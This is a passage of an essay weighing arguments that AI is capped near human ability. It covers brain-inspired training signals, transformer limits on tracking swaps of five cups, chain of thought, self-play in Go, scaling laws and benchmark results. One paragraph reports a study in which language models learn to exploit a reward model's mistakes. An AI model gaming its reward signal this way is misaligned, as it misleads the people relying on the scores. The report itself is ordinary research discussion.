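Marblestone divides AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, which are the costs that training tries to lower or the rewards it tries to raise. He thinks AI has substantially mastered the first two and that training signals are the most neglected. The main signal for a language model is still very simple: next-word prediction. He has suspected since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised signals, each training some part of the cortex on what the animal will need.

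He builds on the work of Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, whose *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* divides the brain in two. The Learning Subsystem makes up over 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. Its output is useless at first, and it learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has largely built-in behaviour and sends the rewards and other signals from which the rest of the brain learns. On this theory, a squirrel learns to bury nuts and a person learns to seek status partly because their brainstems reward different things.

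The theory has to explain how a fixed system can reward something that played no part in its evolution. The hypothalamus has no built-in concept of an eminent scientist, yet a young researcher who makes a mistake in front of one feels ashamed. Byrnes proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, which monitor activity in the Learning Subsystem and learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. For example, a baby laughs when it detects mild danger but is otherwise safe, as when somebody tickles it. An assessor learns which patterns of thought tend to come before the laugh. Years later, the same assessor can respond to a joke, although the built-in circuit cannot recognize jokes.

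Marblestone reviews the evidence and calls the theory far from validated in its details. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had encoded its instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the centre where the fly learns associations. The best case is the songbird, whose brain computes its own rewards from something it has learned. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises, and its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came out closer to the memory or further from it. These error signals go quiet when the bird sings to a potential mate.

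General intelligence may not need all of this. Byrnes sorts the contents of the Steering Subsystem by whether a machine would need them, and his list of essentials is short and tentative. It contains curiosity, perhaps a tendency to attend to people, speech or technology, and some help in setting up the learning system. He suspects that a machine may need the first two only early in training. He leaves out social instincts such as guilt and sympathy, since some people who seem to lack them understand the world perfectly well.

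Byrnes says that both subsystems are essential, and does not think that reward signals matter more than wiring. He observes that the forebrain structures that do most of the learning take up 87 per cent of the brain's volume in people, 51 per cent in chickens and 22 per cent in frogs. The idea that the unknowns lie in the training signals comes from Marblestone, not Byrnes. According to Marblestone, Byrnes expects that language models will not scale to general intelligence, and that engineers will arrive at something like the brain's two-part design.

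Language models already have a partial substitute for an innate teacher. An infant needs a built-in reason to attend to speech because its surroundings are full of other things. A language model is trained almost entirely on what people thought worth writing down, so human drives have already influenced which data it learns from. Developers also add rewards, for instance for answers that people prefer or for programs that pass tests. These rewards are crude compared with those Byrnes describes, and that may explain some of the difference in sample efficiency, though nobody has measured how much.

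If Marblestone is right, the missing training signals can be added in software, without a new chip or a copy of a dendrite. Finding the right signals would be harder, and he thinks it would take very large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. That is a reason to expect delay, but it isn't evidence of a permanent ceiling.

### The NeuroAI programme

Zador and a large group of co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, turned the general idea into a research programme in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023). NeuroAI is their name for work that joins neuroscience and AI. They observe that machines have done best at recent, distinctively human skills such as chess and language, and worst at things every animal does. A mouse finds its way through undergrowth, copes with an injured leg and learns where the cat sleeps.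 Such abilities evolved over more than 500 million years, and the group thinks human intelligence depends on them.

"Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI" proposes replacing the original Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to match a living one at dealing with the physical world. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The tests can begin with simple animals and work up to more complex ones. The paper argues that a machine that could do what a mouse does would be most of the way to matching a person. To build such machines, it recommends training researchers in both neuroscience and AI, building shared platforms for testing, and funding basic research on how nervous systems compute.

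This programme is a prediction about where the next improvements will come from, and the proposed tests would show whether it is correct. It does not imply that present networks have reached a limit. The assumption most open to doubt is about which abilities are harder to achieve. A machine that writes proofs but can't climb a tree is missing something basic if general intelligence has to be built on animal skills. Otherwise, it lacks only a body and some skills that go with one. Evolution did build general intelligence on animal skills, but it had no library of human writing to start from.

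### Birds and planes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI and became known for forecasting very rapid AI progress, responds to arguments that AI will be hard to build because the brain is complex. He points out that evolution typically produces complex, mysterious and efficient designs, even where a simple, inefficient design that anyone could understand would serve human purposes almost as well, or better. He concludes that the brain's having these properties is "almost zero evidence" that transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, will be hard to build.

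The brain would be complicated whether intelligence were easy or hard to engineer, because everything that evolves is complicated. Its complexity is therefore little evidence either way. Birds have hollow bones, feathers they can adjust individually, and muscles that repair themselves. The first aeroplanes flew with spruce, muslin and a petrol engine, though they used energy much less efficiently than birds do.

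This reply works against a bare list of the brain's mechanisms, and it answers most of the argument from dendrites. It is less effective against a claim about function. *Why Brains Beat AI*, which responds to Kokotajlo's later forecasts, gives brains the edge in complexity, plasticity and social learning. His argument addresses only complexity. Plasticity and social learning are functions, and a machine that lacked both would be worse off however simple its design.

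The history of flight has an example of this too. Otto Lilienthal made about two thousand glides in the 1890s, steering by swinging his body, and died in 1896 after a gust stalled his glider. He had enough lift, but shifting his weight was a poor substitute for the control birds have, and a larger wing would not have fixed that. An observer in 1896 who applied Kokotajlo's argument would have been right to ignore the feathers, but couldn't have learned from it whether control could be ignored too.

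The reply therefore fails wherever intelligence needs a function that has no practical substitute. The most likely candidate at present is continual learning, followed by learning from few examples where data are scarce. Both have partial substitutes, such as replay, notes, more data and more computation, but nobody has shown whether these will be enough.

Even a brain function with no substitute would not set a ceiling for machines in general, because engineers might build the function itself. The Wright brothers copied one thing that birds do without copying other features, such as feathers. They noticed that birds twisted their wingtips to turn, and built a glider whose wings twisted when the pilot pulled on wires.

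## Whether optimisation can exceed the limits of its framework

Training adjusts a neural network's weights but leaves its framework unchanged, whereas the Wright brothers gained control of their aircraft by changing the design of the wing. People who believe in a ceiling often argue that this kind of optimisation cannot take a machine beyond the design it started with.

Training cannot exceed the limits of its framework, because it can only choose among the networks that the framework allows. But this does not show that those limits are near human ability. Chess players can only choose among legal moves, yet nobody has come close to exhausting what the rules permit. A framework holds machines near human ability only if no setting of the weights would do better, training cannot find the settings that would, or the training signal does not favour them.

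### What a network can compute

The universal approximation theorem seems to favour the networks in terms of what their weights could do at best. Under the theorem, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as one likes, provided its activation function is not a polynomial. George Cybenko proved a version of the theorem in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik and colleagues.

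Squaring a number shows how this works. Let r(x) be x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The network

g(x) = r(x) + 2r(x − 1) + 2r(x − 2) + … + 2r(x − 9)

has ten hidden units and equals x² at every whole number from 0 to 10. At 3, for example, it gives 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. Between whole numbers it follows straight lines, which are never off by more than 0.25. A hundred units, spaced ten times as closely, would cut the largest error to 0.0025.

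The theorem puts no useful limit on the size of the network. Ten points cover the range of one input, but two inputs need a grid of 100 points, and a picture of ten by ten pixels, with 100 inputs, needs 10¹⁰⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most real tasks have structure that lets a much smaller network work, but the theorem does not guarantee this. Training may also fail to find the right weights, as Landgrebe and Smith point out; the weights in this example came from algebra. The theorem also does not apply outside the chosen range. Above 10, g continues in a straight line with a slope of 19, so at 20 it gives 290 instead of 400, and improving the fit between 0 and 10 will not correct that.

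The theorem also applies to a fixed number of inputs and allows a different network for each number. A language model has to use the same layers and weights for a ten-word question and a fifty-thousand-word document. Researchers have proved that transformers cannot do some tasks under this constraint.

#### Five cups

A transformer processes all the positions in a text at once, using the same number of layers however long the text is. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that this limits it to a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve it, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold, much as a McCulloch–Pitts neuron does. TC⁰ includes multiplication and sorting, but it seems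 to exclude problems that can only be solved in steps that each depend on the one before.

Following swaps among five cups is work of this kind. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give a similar example with balls. Put cups A to E in positions 1 to 5, with a coin under A, and make three swaps:

| Positions swapped | Cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
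| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

The coin ends up at position 5. Someone following the swaps only has to remember which of the 120 possible arrangements is current, and a recurrent network can do the same with its internal state. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, one-layer recurrent networks learned to track such rearrangements at lengths where transformers with a fixed number of layers failed. Common state-space models also failed. They carry a state from step to step, but update it in a simplified way that is easy to run in parallel. The same problem arises when following pieces on a chessboard, people trading objects in a story, or variables in a program. *Debugging code world models* (2026) uses a version written as code with five variables.

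The number five matters because of a theorem David Barrington published in 1986. Tracking rearrangements of five or more objects is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹, which includes working out whether a long logical formula is true. Shallow circuits are enough for four or fewer. The limit on transformers in this example depends on NC¹ being larger than TC⁰, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

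Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the limit concerns only exact answers to sufficiently long inputs, and that a transformer may solve short cases easily. Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, also shortens the work. This can be done without knowing where the cups are, because swapping 1 and 3 and then 3 and 5 always moves whatever is at position 1 to 5, whatever is at 5 to 3, and whatever is at 3 to 1. Eight swaps take three rounds, a thousand take ten and a million take twenty. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that language models trained on the task learn to combine swaps in roughly this way. Some also check whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 arrangements. If each round takes a layer or two, a model with a hundred layers has more than enough for any list of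 swaps a person would write.

Training may not make good use of those layers. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a related puzzle, in which each step is one of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. The networks had to answer at once, although during training they saw the correct arrangement after every step. With two layers they could follow about 8 steps, with four about 30, and with eight about 110. If each extra layer had doubled the number of steps, as the method of combining pairs allows, eight layers would have followed about 500.

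#### Writing the steps down

The 2022 proof does not cover a transformer that reads its own output. Most chatbots do this, and many write a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the gain depends on how many steps the transformer can write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is slight at best. If it grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can imitate any machine with a fixed number of internal states, which covers the cups. If it can grow as any power of the length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for a manageable problem. These constructions assume slightly idealised attention and a small change to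 the standard layers. With no limit on the steps, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, and so any computer program, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

In the cup puzzle, a model that writes out the arrangement after every swap only has to read the last arrangement and the next swap, then write down the result. The small transformers of He and colleagues solved the puzzle perfectly this way at every length up to 128 steps. When the researchers replaced the written steps with meaningless filler of the same length, accuracy fell to about 1.7 per cent, the rate of a random guess among 60, so the extra computing time did not help without the content. Writing down only every second arrangement, or fewer, did not work either.

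Removing an expressive ceiling does not ensure that a model can solve a problem. He and colleagues also gave a written version of the puzzle to Qwen3-32B, a language model released in 2025 whose weights anyone can download. Without a chain of thought, its accuracy was close to chance. With one, it solved 62 per cent of four-step puzzles but 29 per cent of eight-step puzzles, and none of the models they tested got above 7.5 per cent on longer ones. Writing out the steps made the answer reachable in principle, but the models still made mistakes in those steps.

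Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but anyone who knows the method can do it on paper. Paper gives them somewhere to store intermediate results, so they can do more than the brain can do unaided, without any change to the brain's design. Similarly, a limit on what a transformer can do in one pass does not necessarily apply to a system that keeps notes, searches files and runs programs.

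The cups example therefore supports the premise about optimisation, but only in a narrow form. Training cannot get a transformer past the limit on a single pass, because the proof holds for every possible setting of the weights. Engineers got past it by letting the model read what it had written, without inventing a new type of unit or layer. The example does not fit the inherited-limits version, because recurrent networks are closer to the brain and do not have this limit, so transformers cannot have inherited it from the brain. It fits the missing-parts version better, because transformers lacked recurrence and written text could substitute for it.

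### What training can find

Jérémie Sublime, a computer scientist at the ISEP engineering school in Paris, argues more broadly in *The AI Race* that the way neural networks learn rules out general intelligence, for several reasons. Their inputs and outputs have a fixed format. They can learn only what an objective function can express, and that function must be differentiable so that gradient descent has a slope to follow. The descent will probably end in a local minimum, a setting that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Repeated training brings diminishing returns, and changing the architecture to escape these limits means starting again.

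The point about fixed formats is true of a particular network. Sublime's example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat professionals at the video game StarCraft II but at first could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it knew. But a fixed format can still carry varied content. People's senses are fixed too, yet doctors can use X-rays, which no one can see, because a machine turns them into pictures. Similarly, a program that reads and writes text can work with anything engineers can convert to text, including commands to other programs.

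Training requires a differentiable objective, but the rule that scores each attempt need not be differentiable. Suppose a network plays move A with probability p and move B otherwise, and that A always wins (1 point) while B always loses (0 points). The average score is p, so its slope with respect to p is 1. A training program can find that slope without any information about how the scoring rule works. It multiplies each score by the slope of the logarithm of the probability of the move played, then averages the results. For A, the product is 1 × 1/p. For B, it is zero because the score is zero. Since A comes up in a share p of the games, the average is p × 1/p = 1, which matches the slope of the average score. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system on rewards for its own actions, often works this way. The designer needs a way to tell good results from bad ones, which can be hard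 to find, but doesn't need a formula for the best move.

Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that local minima seldom stop a large network from improving. At a local minimum the error must rise in every direction, and with millions of weights there is nearly always some direction in which it falls. Most points where the error is level are saddle points, shaped like mountain passes, which slow the descent but do not end it. A network that did get stuck in a local minimum might still perform very well. Evolution also improves by small steps and cannot search for the best design, so the human brain is very unlikely to be the best possible one.

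#### Shrinking gains

Sublime's most ambitious argument is that learning must eventually stop. He pictures the problems in a field as a line. The training examples cover one stretch of it, and the trained network can handle a stretch that may be shorter or longer. A function L measures the difference. It is negative if the network cannot handle even its examples, zero if it handles only those, and positive if it generalises. In repeated training, such as when a program plays against itself, the longer stretch supplies the examples for the next round. Sublime lists as a known property of L that, for a given network and problem, it tends to zero as the number of examples grows, and he concludes that "improvement will decrease and stop at some point".

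The conclusion does not follow, because gains can shrink towards zero without their total having any limit. If successive rounds add 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total eventually passes any given number, because the third and fourth gains together exceed 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. If the rounds add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on instead, the total never reaches 1. Sublime's property holds in both cases. He would need evidence of how fast the gains shrink to tell which case applies, and he gives none.

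An unlimited total may still be out of reach in practice. The first series passes 10 only after 12,367 rounds, and 20 only after about 272 million, so a trainer with limited computing power would reach a practical ceiling at a modest total. A fixed network also has an absolute limit. It has finitely many weights, each stored to finitely many digits, so it has finitely many possible settings, and one of them must be at least as good as all the others. But neither this limit nor a bounded series gives any reason to place the ceiling at human level.

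Sublime's conditions also contradict his own account. He states that L never falls as the training examples become more numerous and more representative, and also that it tends to zero. Together, these conditions mean that L can never be above zero, so no network could generalise, yet he describes networks that do. Dropping the first condition would remove the contradiction. Even then, an L of zero would not necessarily mean that the network is limited. If the examples cover the whole line, L is zero because the network can already do everything and has nothing left to generalise to.

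#### Starting again from scratch

Sublime is wrong that any change to a network's architecture produces a new network which "has to be re-trained from scratch". He says this to answer the objection that engineers could change the architecture between rounds, though he grants that some of the earlier knowledge might be reusable. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) had already shown how to enlarge a trained network without changing what it computes. Suppose a unit has an output of 0.6 and an outgoing weight of 2, so that it adds 1.2 to the next unit. If two copies replace it, each with an outgoing weight of 1, the next unit still receives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The larger network starts with everything the smaller one had learned, and training continues from there.

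The input format can change as well. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) adapted a language model to take in pictures and video. They kept its weights unchanged and inserted new layers between the old ones. A multiplier on the new layers started at zero, so the model initially behaved exactly as it had before. Training then adjusted the new layers.

A weaker form of Sublime's claim has some support. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of work at OpenAI on a program that played the video game Dota 2. The game and the network changed repeatedly, and the team carried the trained weights over with techniques they called surgery. Afterwards they trained a new network from scratch on the final design, and it beat the altered one in 98 per cent of games. Starting again may therefore give a better result,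 though it isn't compulsory. This doesn't set a ceiling either, since a company that can afford one training run can usually afford another.

### Learning from human work

It is natural to expect a network that learns by imitating people to stop at about their level. This is the simplest explanation of why a ceiling would fall at human ability rather than somewhere else, and it has nothing to do with the brain. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) says that data from human experts "may impose a ceiling" on systems trained with it, and describes a program trained without such data.

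AlphaGo Zero, built at DeepMind, learned the board game Go from its rules alone. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program explores about 1,600 continuations, using the network to choose which lines to follow and to evaluate the resulting positions. This search usually picks better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusts the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from, so the program doesn't need a stronger player to teach it.

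It began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the earlier program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and at the end of the three days it won a match between them by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, took 40 days and 29 million games. (Sublime's article has much higher figures, about 15 million games and then a further 200 million.)

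Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse, losing to AlphaGo Zero within the first day of training. AlphaGo Zero, which was self-taught, rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later abandoned some of them for previously unknown variations.

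Much of the program's strength came from the search and, as with the cups, the component alone was much weaker than the whole system. On the paper's rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, the complete program scored 5,185. The network alone scored 3,055, a little below the early version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015.

AlphaGo Zero refutes the claim that an artificial neural network can never surpass people at a demanding intellectual task. It does not show how far the method extends, because Go has exact rules, an undisputed score, and games that a computer can easily play in large numbers. DeepMind next extended the method to chess and shogi, which share these advantages (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). Even in Go, self-play can leave weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies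 Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to look for them in KataGo, a strong program that also learns from self-play. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, using a strategy that human amateurs could learn.

#### Better than its teachers

A network can also surpass the people it imitates without being trained to maximise a score. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers to predict the next character in written records of chess games from the site Lichess, using only games between players below a certain rating. The networks were not given the board positions or the rules, and they received no reward for winning. The network trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of around 1500, as did the one trained on players rated up to 1300.

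They did this only when the researchers lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how much chance there is in the choice of moves. Suppose that in some position half of the players find the good move and a tenth make each of five different mistakes. A network that picks moves in these proportions will blunder half the time, just as the players do. At a temperature near zero, it always picks the most common move, which is the good one. In effect it takes a vote among the players, which produces better play than most of them manage individually. Zhang and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a network that reproduces the proportions faithfully can never beat the best of the experts it learned from, so the improvement has to come from the lower temperature.

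A vote corrects only mistakes on which people disagree. If six players in ten make the same mistake, the network at low temperature will make it every time. This may be why a third network, trained on players rated up to 1500, played no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in that group's moves. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random mistakes. They add that their results are not evidence that a model can devise solutions a human expert could not. Averaging removes noise from what people already know, so it could make a machine better than almost every individual in a field without taking it beyond what the field knows.

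Human writing also records things that its writers did not have to predict. Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, scientists can write the results section of a paper by reporting what happened in their experiment, without having predicted it. A model that could predict such results would know more about nature than they did. Next-word prediction therefore continues to reward improvement beyond the human level. It may still be a poor way to get superhuman answers, because a model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to respond to a request for an undiscovered proof with the kind of attempt a person would write.

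#### When there is no score and no useful vote

Self-play needs an outcome that a program can check, and voting needs people whose mistakes differ. A program can check a formal proof in mathematics or run good tests on code, just as it can score a game of Go. A proposal for reforming a school system meets neither condition, because its results take years to appear and depend on many other things, and the people who might vote on it have largely read the same books and make the same mistakes.

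For tasks like this, developers mostly rely on human judgement. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a second network, the reward model, to predict those verdicts, and then train the first network to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This can take a machine somewhat beyond what its judges could have produced, because people can often recognise a better answer than they can write. But the reward model makes mistakes, and training can reinforce answers that exploit them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in a simulation. They used one large reward model to represent the true preferences, trained others to copy its verdicts, and optimised language models to score well with the copies. The true score rose at first and then fell, as the language models learned to exploit the copies' mistakes.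 The decline came later when the copies were larger and trained on more verdicts.

There is some evidence that a model can do better than the poor judge it learns from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, at about the level of GPT-2, to simulate people supervising a machine more capable than themselves. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 did not simply copy the weaker model's mistakes, and it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 when the training method encouraged it to favour its own confident answers. Presumably GPT-4 already had the relevant knowledge from its earlier training and needed the weaker model's answers only to identify the task. But the gain was much smaller when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is the task in the study most like judging a school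 reform.

Judges have an easier job when the machine shows its working. He and colleagues derive from their theorems what a grader can check if it reads a chain of thought in a single pass. If each step follows from the question and a few earlier steps, the grader can check every step separately. For example, it can check a list of the cups' positions after every swap by comparing each line with the line before and one swap. But if the chain skips a long stretch of work, the grader cannot check the jump without doing the missing work itself. A human reader is in much the same position with an argument for a school reform, and also has no rule for deciding whether one step follows from another. If learning from people imposes a ceiling anywhere, it is most likely on tasks like making such an argument, at about the level of the best argument that judges can still tell from a merely persuasive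 one.

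## What scaling has achieved and where it falls short

AI systems have kept improving, and this is the main evidence for people who expect scaling to reach general intelligence. *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton, describes how researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into programs, and how general methods that could use more computation repeatedly overtook those programs. If this pattern holds, nobody needs to find the parts of the brain that current networks lack, because larger networks with more data will develop substitutes for them or turn out not to need any.

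Past success supports this view, and so does the fact that some of the improvement is predictable. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, its engineers used models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation to forecast GPT-4's final error at predicting text. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the forecast was accurate.

### What a scaling law predicts

Such forecasts use a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models at DeepMind and fitted

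L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. L is the loss, the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, −ln p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The term A/Nᵃ is the error from having too small a model, and B/Dᵇ is the error from having too little data. E is the loss that would remain if model size and data were both unlimited.

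The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. They are now historical, since they describe DeepMind's models and text of 2022. Applied to two DeepMind models of that period, they give:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.0521 | 0.2511 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0835 | 0.1632 | 1.937 |

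Chinchilla and Gopher took about the same amount of computation to train. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, but the formula predicted it would perform better because Gopher had been trained on too little text for its size. Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on most tests.

The formula also implies that small improvements require much more computation. A model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and ten times its data would need about a hundred times the computation, and its predicted loss is 1.814, only 0.12 lower than Chinchilla's. These losses correspond to uncertainty among 6.9 equally likely next tokens for Chinchilla and 6.1 for the larger model.

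E mostly reflects how unpredictable the text is, although it looks like the ceiling sceptics are after because no amount of scaling takes the loss below it. Suppose a document records a thousand tosses of a fair coin. Even the best possible predictor can only give heads and tails a probability of one half each, so its loss stays at 0.69 per toss. Ordinary writing also contains many details that can't be fully predicted, such as the name of a stranger's cat. Loss is also a poor scale for human intelligence, since Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* that people are worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models.

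E, however, is estimated from where the curve is heading, not measured directly. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the same results in *Chinchilla Scaling* and estimated E at about 1.82. Part of E might also consist of patterns that a better design could learn but this family of networks never would. That part would be a real ceiling, but the formula cannot separate it from randomness in the text.

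A falling loss does not guarantee any particular ability, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a hard calculation, and training raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.00022, so the model could learn to calculate while the loss curve barely changes. It could also lower the average a lot by predicting names and punctuation better, without learning to calculate.

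Abilities are even harder to forecast on long tasks. If one mistake ruins a fifty-step task, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds about once in 200 attempts, and one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds about three times in five. A small, steady improvement on each step can therefore look like a sudden leap on the whole task. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many reported leaps come from such all-or-nothing scoring.

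### Unfamiliar puzzles and hard mathematics

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well models solve problems they have not met before. In ARC-AGI-1, published in 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For years scaling barely helped. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet recalls that GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5 per cent in 2024. That December o3, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7 per cent. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 per cent, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests.

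ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. A player has to try moves, learn what they do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. People can solve all of the games. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a human baseline, not just on how many games it solves. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

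When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best score was 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These results came from ARC Prize's Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves, and this one lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9 per cent when ARC Prize ran it on a Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

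ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, even in games the machines could solve. With the Provider Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. That baseline is the median among members of the public who finished the level, so it is not an expert standard. Astra therefore learned from less experience within a game than people did, although it had seen vastly more text than any of them beforehand.

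Scale alone also cannot explain Astra's higher score, because changing the harness raised it by 37 points without adding parameters or training. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best score on the Standard harness. Press reports had widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent without mentioning that the two used different harnesses.

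OpenAI had examined the same effect in July. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The same model scored 38.3 per cent when OpenAI's engineers kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead. Much of the model's apparent inability to learn had come from losing this information. As with the cups, engineers supplied what was missing without changing the network.

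Mathematics has followed a similar course. FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems whose answers a program can check. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote its hardest level, Tier 4, as short research projects. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98 per cent on Tier 4. The scores are not strictly comparable because the problems changed, but corrections on that scale cannot explain the rise.

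Problems with known answers cannot show whether a machine can do new mathematics. In late November 2026, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the report is right, it is very strong evidence against a human-level ceiling in mathematics, though a machine and a person share the credit.

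It is unknown how much of this progress came from scaling. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and companies seldom publish the size of their best models or what they trained them on. Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, so it can count as scaling in one sense, but it also changes the training signal, which is part of the framework. The record is much better evidence that these methods keep working together than that making the same design bigger is enough.

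### Reliability and judgment

A benchmark score usually combines results on many short, tidy problems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs for each one. It then fits a curve for each model relating task length to the chance of success, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times in five.

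A model's 50 per cent horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, can be far longer than its horizon at higher reliability. If doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, a model with even odds on a 16-hour task has odds of 4 to 1, or 80 per cent, on a 4-hour task, and reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of under ten minutes. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026 and put its 50 per cent horizon at 16 hours or more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80 per cent horizon of about 4 hours for the same model. In early 2020 the 80 per cent horizon was a few seconds.

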